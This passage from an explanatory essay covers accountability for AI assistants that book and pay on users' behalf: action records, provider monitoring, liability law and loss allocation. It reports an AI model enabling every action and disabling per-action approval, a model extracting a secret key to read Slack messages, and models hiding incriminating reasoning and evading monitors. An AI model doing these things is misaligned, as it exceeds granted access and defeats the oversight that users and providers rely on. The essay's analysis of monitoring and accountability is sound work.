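|---|---|---|
| Action | Paid $120 to Osteria Blu, Monday, 2:12 pm | Matching the bank statement |
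| Sources | The user's request; the restaurant's terms at 2:09 pm; the allergy note of 14 April | Finding where a mistake began |
| Permission used | The user's approval at 2:11 pm, for this payment only | Establishing what the user agreed to |
| Changes made | One new booking; one payment | Spotting anything extra |
| How to undo it | Cancel with the booking code before Thursday for a full refund | Getting the money back in time |

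The sources should include a copy of the terms, or at least the relevant lines, because the restaurant may change its page. The record should also list refused and failed requests. If the assistant tried to open the user's email and the harness blocked it, the user will want to know even though nothing changed.

Permissions deserve particular attention when an agent sets up other software. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to create an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results. The model enabled every available action across the user's chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. A log entry reading "created helper" would have been accurate but would have omitted these dangerous settings.

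An undo button can easily lead users to expect that more can be reversed than is possible. The harness can restore a deleted calendar entry exactly, but it can only follow a mistaken email with a correction. Some undo steps must also happen in a certain order. If the user deletes a booking confirmation before cancelling the booking, they may lose the code needed for the refund. The record is also another copy of the user's personal data, so it needs to expire, but only after the period for disputing a payment has ended.

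A full trajectory is too long for most people to read. A good design would first show a one-page list of actions, with the sources and raw tool results behind each entry. ChatGPT agent went partway toward this by letting users switch between a view of its reasoning and actions and a view of its virtual desktop, according to the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents and what their developers disclose about them. In a dispute, the list of actions is more reliable than the reasoning, because the harness can confirm each action against the tool's response.

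The 2025 edition of the Index, published in February 2026, covered 30 agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. The only outside testing listed for ChatGPT agent, one of the fuller entries, was SecureBio's work on biological risks. That work is important, but it does not test whether the agent completes everyday tasks correctly, such as booking the right restaurant.

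### Monitoring by the provider

A provider can find problems that no individual user would notice, such as a fault that adds a second deposit to one booking in 10,000. It can also stop an agent while its user is asleep. OpenAI automatically monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools in the company's public products, and says this takes significant computing power.

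To estimate how often serious problems would occur, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one flagged case, GPT-6 Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The tasks came from OpenAI's engineers, so the rates may be quite different for people who use assistants for everyday tasks such as booking dinner.

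Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less effective. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests. Checking the model's actions avoids part of this problem, because a payment appears in the record whatever the model wrote before making it.

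Monitoring reduces privacy because the monitor must process the same emails, calendars and bank data as the assistant. If people review the alarms, false alarms expose innocent users' data to them. Suppose one task in 2,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. Reviewers would then open about 22 harmless sessions for every real problem the monitor caught, and each session might contain private information such as medical appointments.

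With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI is trying to monitor without giving its staff access to this content. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes the preview that OpenAI announced in August. The preview is meant for business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Such agreements make monitoring difficult because some risks become visible only over many interactions, as when an agent keeps working after being told to stop.

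The system examines related interactions automatically while the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity but not the underlying content. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the data on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. It planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical paper.

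With this design, reviewers would no longer see the harmless sessions, but the false alarms would still occur. A customer can investigate an alarm using its own records, but has to share relevant information with OpenAI to appeal a decision. A hospital wrongly flagged for misuse might therefore have to choose between revealing patients' data and losing access to the model. The preview also doesn't help someone who uses a personal assistant at home and has no technical staff to run the infrastructure.

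### Who may have to answer for a mistake

When a purchase or message goes wrong, the law may hold several parties responsible, sometimes at the same time.

| Party | When it may be responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The assistant made an agreement on the user's behalf | The user cancels too late and loses the deposit |
| Provider | The product was defective, or the company misdescribed it | The assistant ignores a recorded allergy and somebody falls ill |
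| Merchant | It gave false information or didn't deliver what it sold | The restaurant's website leaves out the peanut oil |
| Employer | The assistant acted for the business | The company's assistant books a team dinner that nobody attends |

American contract law dealt with automated buyers long before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool, not a representative with duties of its own, so Osteria Blu can normally hold the user to its cancellation terms. A federal law from 2000 also requires that the agent's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Attribution is easy when the user asked for the booking, but much less clear if a hostile web page hijacked the assistant.

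The 1999 act also lets people escape some mistakes they make when dealing with a merchant's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. It doesn't clearly cover mistakes by the customer's own software. A 2024 model law from the United Nations' trade law commission, which is binding only where a country adopts it, comes closer to covering them. It would stop a merchant from relying on an automated action that the customer couldn't reasonably have expected, if the merchant knew or should have known this. For example, a satay house should suspect an error in a booking for 600 people but would have no reason to question one for six.

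A merchant is also responsible for its own software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when the customer's own assistant makes the mistake.

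*Amazon v. Perplexity* raises the separate question of whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to use a shopping site. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose agent can shop through a user's Amazon account. In March 2026, a federal judge in California barred the agent from password-protected parts of Amazon's site, reasoning that it probably needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the user's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. The order was preliminary, so it didn't settle the question. In the meantime, a user whose assistant shops on a site that doesn't allow agents could lose an order or an account.

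That dispute was partly about whether the agent had identified itself. Sites can set terms only for agents they can recognise. According to the Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent put a cryptographic signature on every web request so that sites could recognise it. A signature also lets a merchant show afterwards which company's agent placed an order.

The European Union's new product liability directive covers harm from the assistant itself. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which could be relevant to an assistant with memory. They can also order a company to disclose evidence and, if it doesn't, presume that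 the product was defective. The company can't exclude this liability in its terms.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. If a defective assistant booked the satay house and the user ended up in hospital, they could claim for the injury. If they noticed in time and lost only the $120 deposit, they couldn't claim under the directive. If the assistant sent a message that revealed someone's bank balance, that person would have to rely on other law, such as data protection.

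### Should the user or the provider pay?

One argument for making users responsible is that they choose the task, grant the permissions and receive the benefit, and often only they know that a recorded preference is out of date. Merchants also need to rely on the bookings they receive. If customers could cancel any purchase by blaming the assistant, merchants would have a good reason to block assistants. Users who never had to pay for mistakes might also connect every account they own and stop checking the results.

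The main argument for holding providers responsible is that they are better able to prevent mistakes. Suppose one booking in 1,000 goes wrong and loses a $120 deposit. A user who makes 50 bookings a year can expect to lose $6, which doesn't justify much effort. A provider that handles ten million bookings would have to pay $1.2 million if it were liable, which would justify paying an engineer to reduce the errors. The provider can also examine the trajectories, change the model and spread the cost over all its customers. But companies usually try to limit their liability in their terms. In 2025, OpenAI's US terms capped it at the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees.

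Users should be held responsible for an action they approved only if the prompt showed the facts that mattered. If they were responsible for whatever they approved, providers would have a reason to ask for approval constantly. Users would then click through the prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, and each click would transfer the risk to them.

It seems fairest to let the merchant rely on an ordinary booking and divide the loss between the user and the provider according to the record. If the allergy note was in the context window and the assistant paid the satay house without mentioning it, the provider should refund the $120. If the confirmation prompt included the allergy and the user tapped yes, the user should bear the loss. The provider holds most of the evidence about any mistake it made, so users need to be able to download the record before they make a claim.
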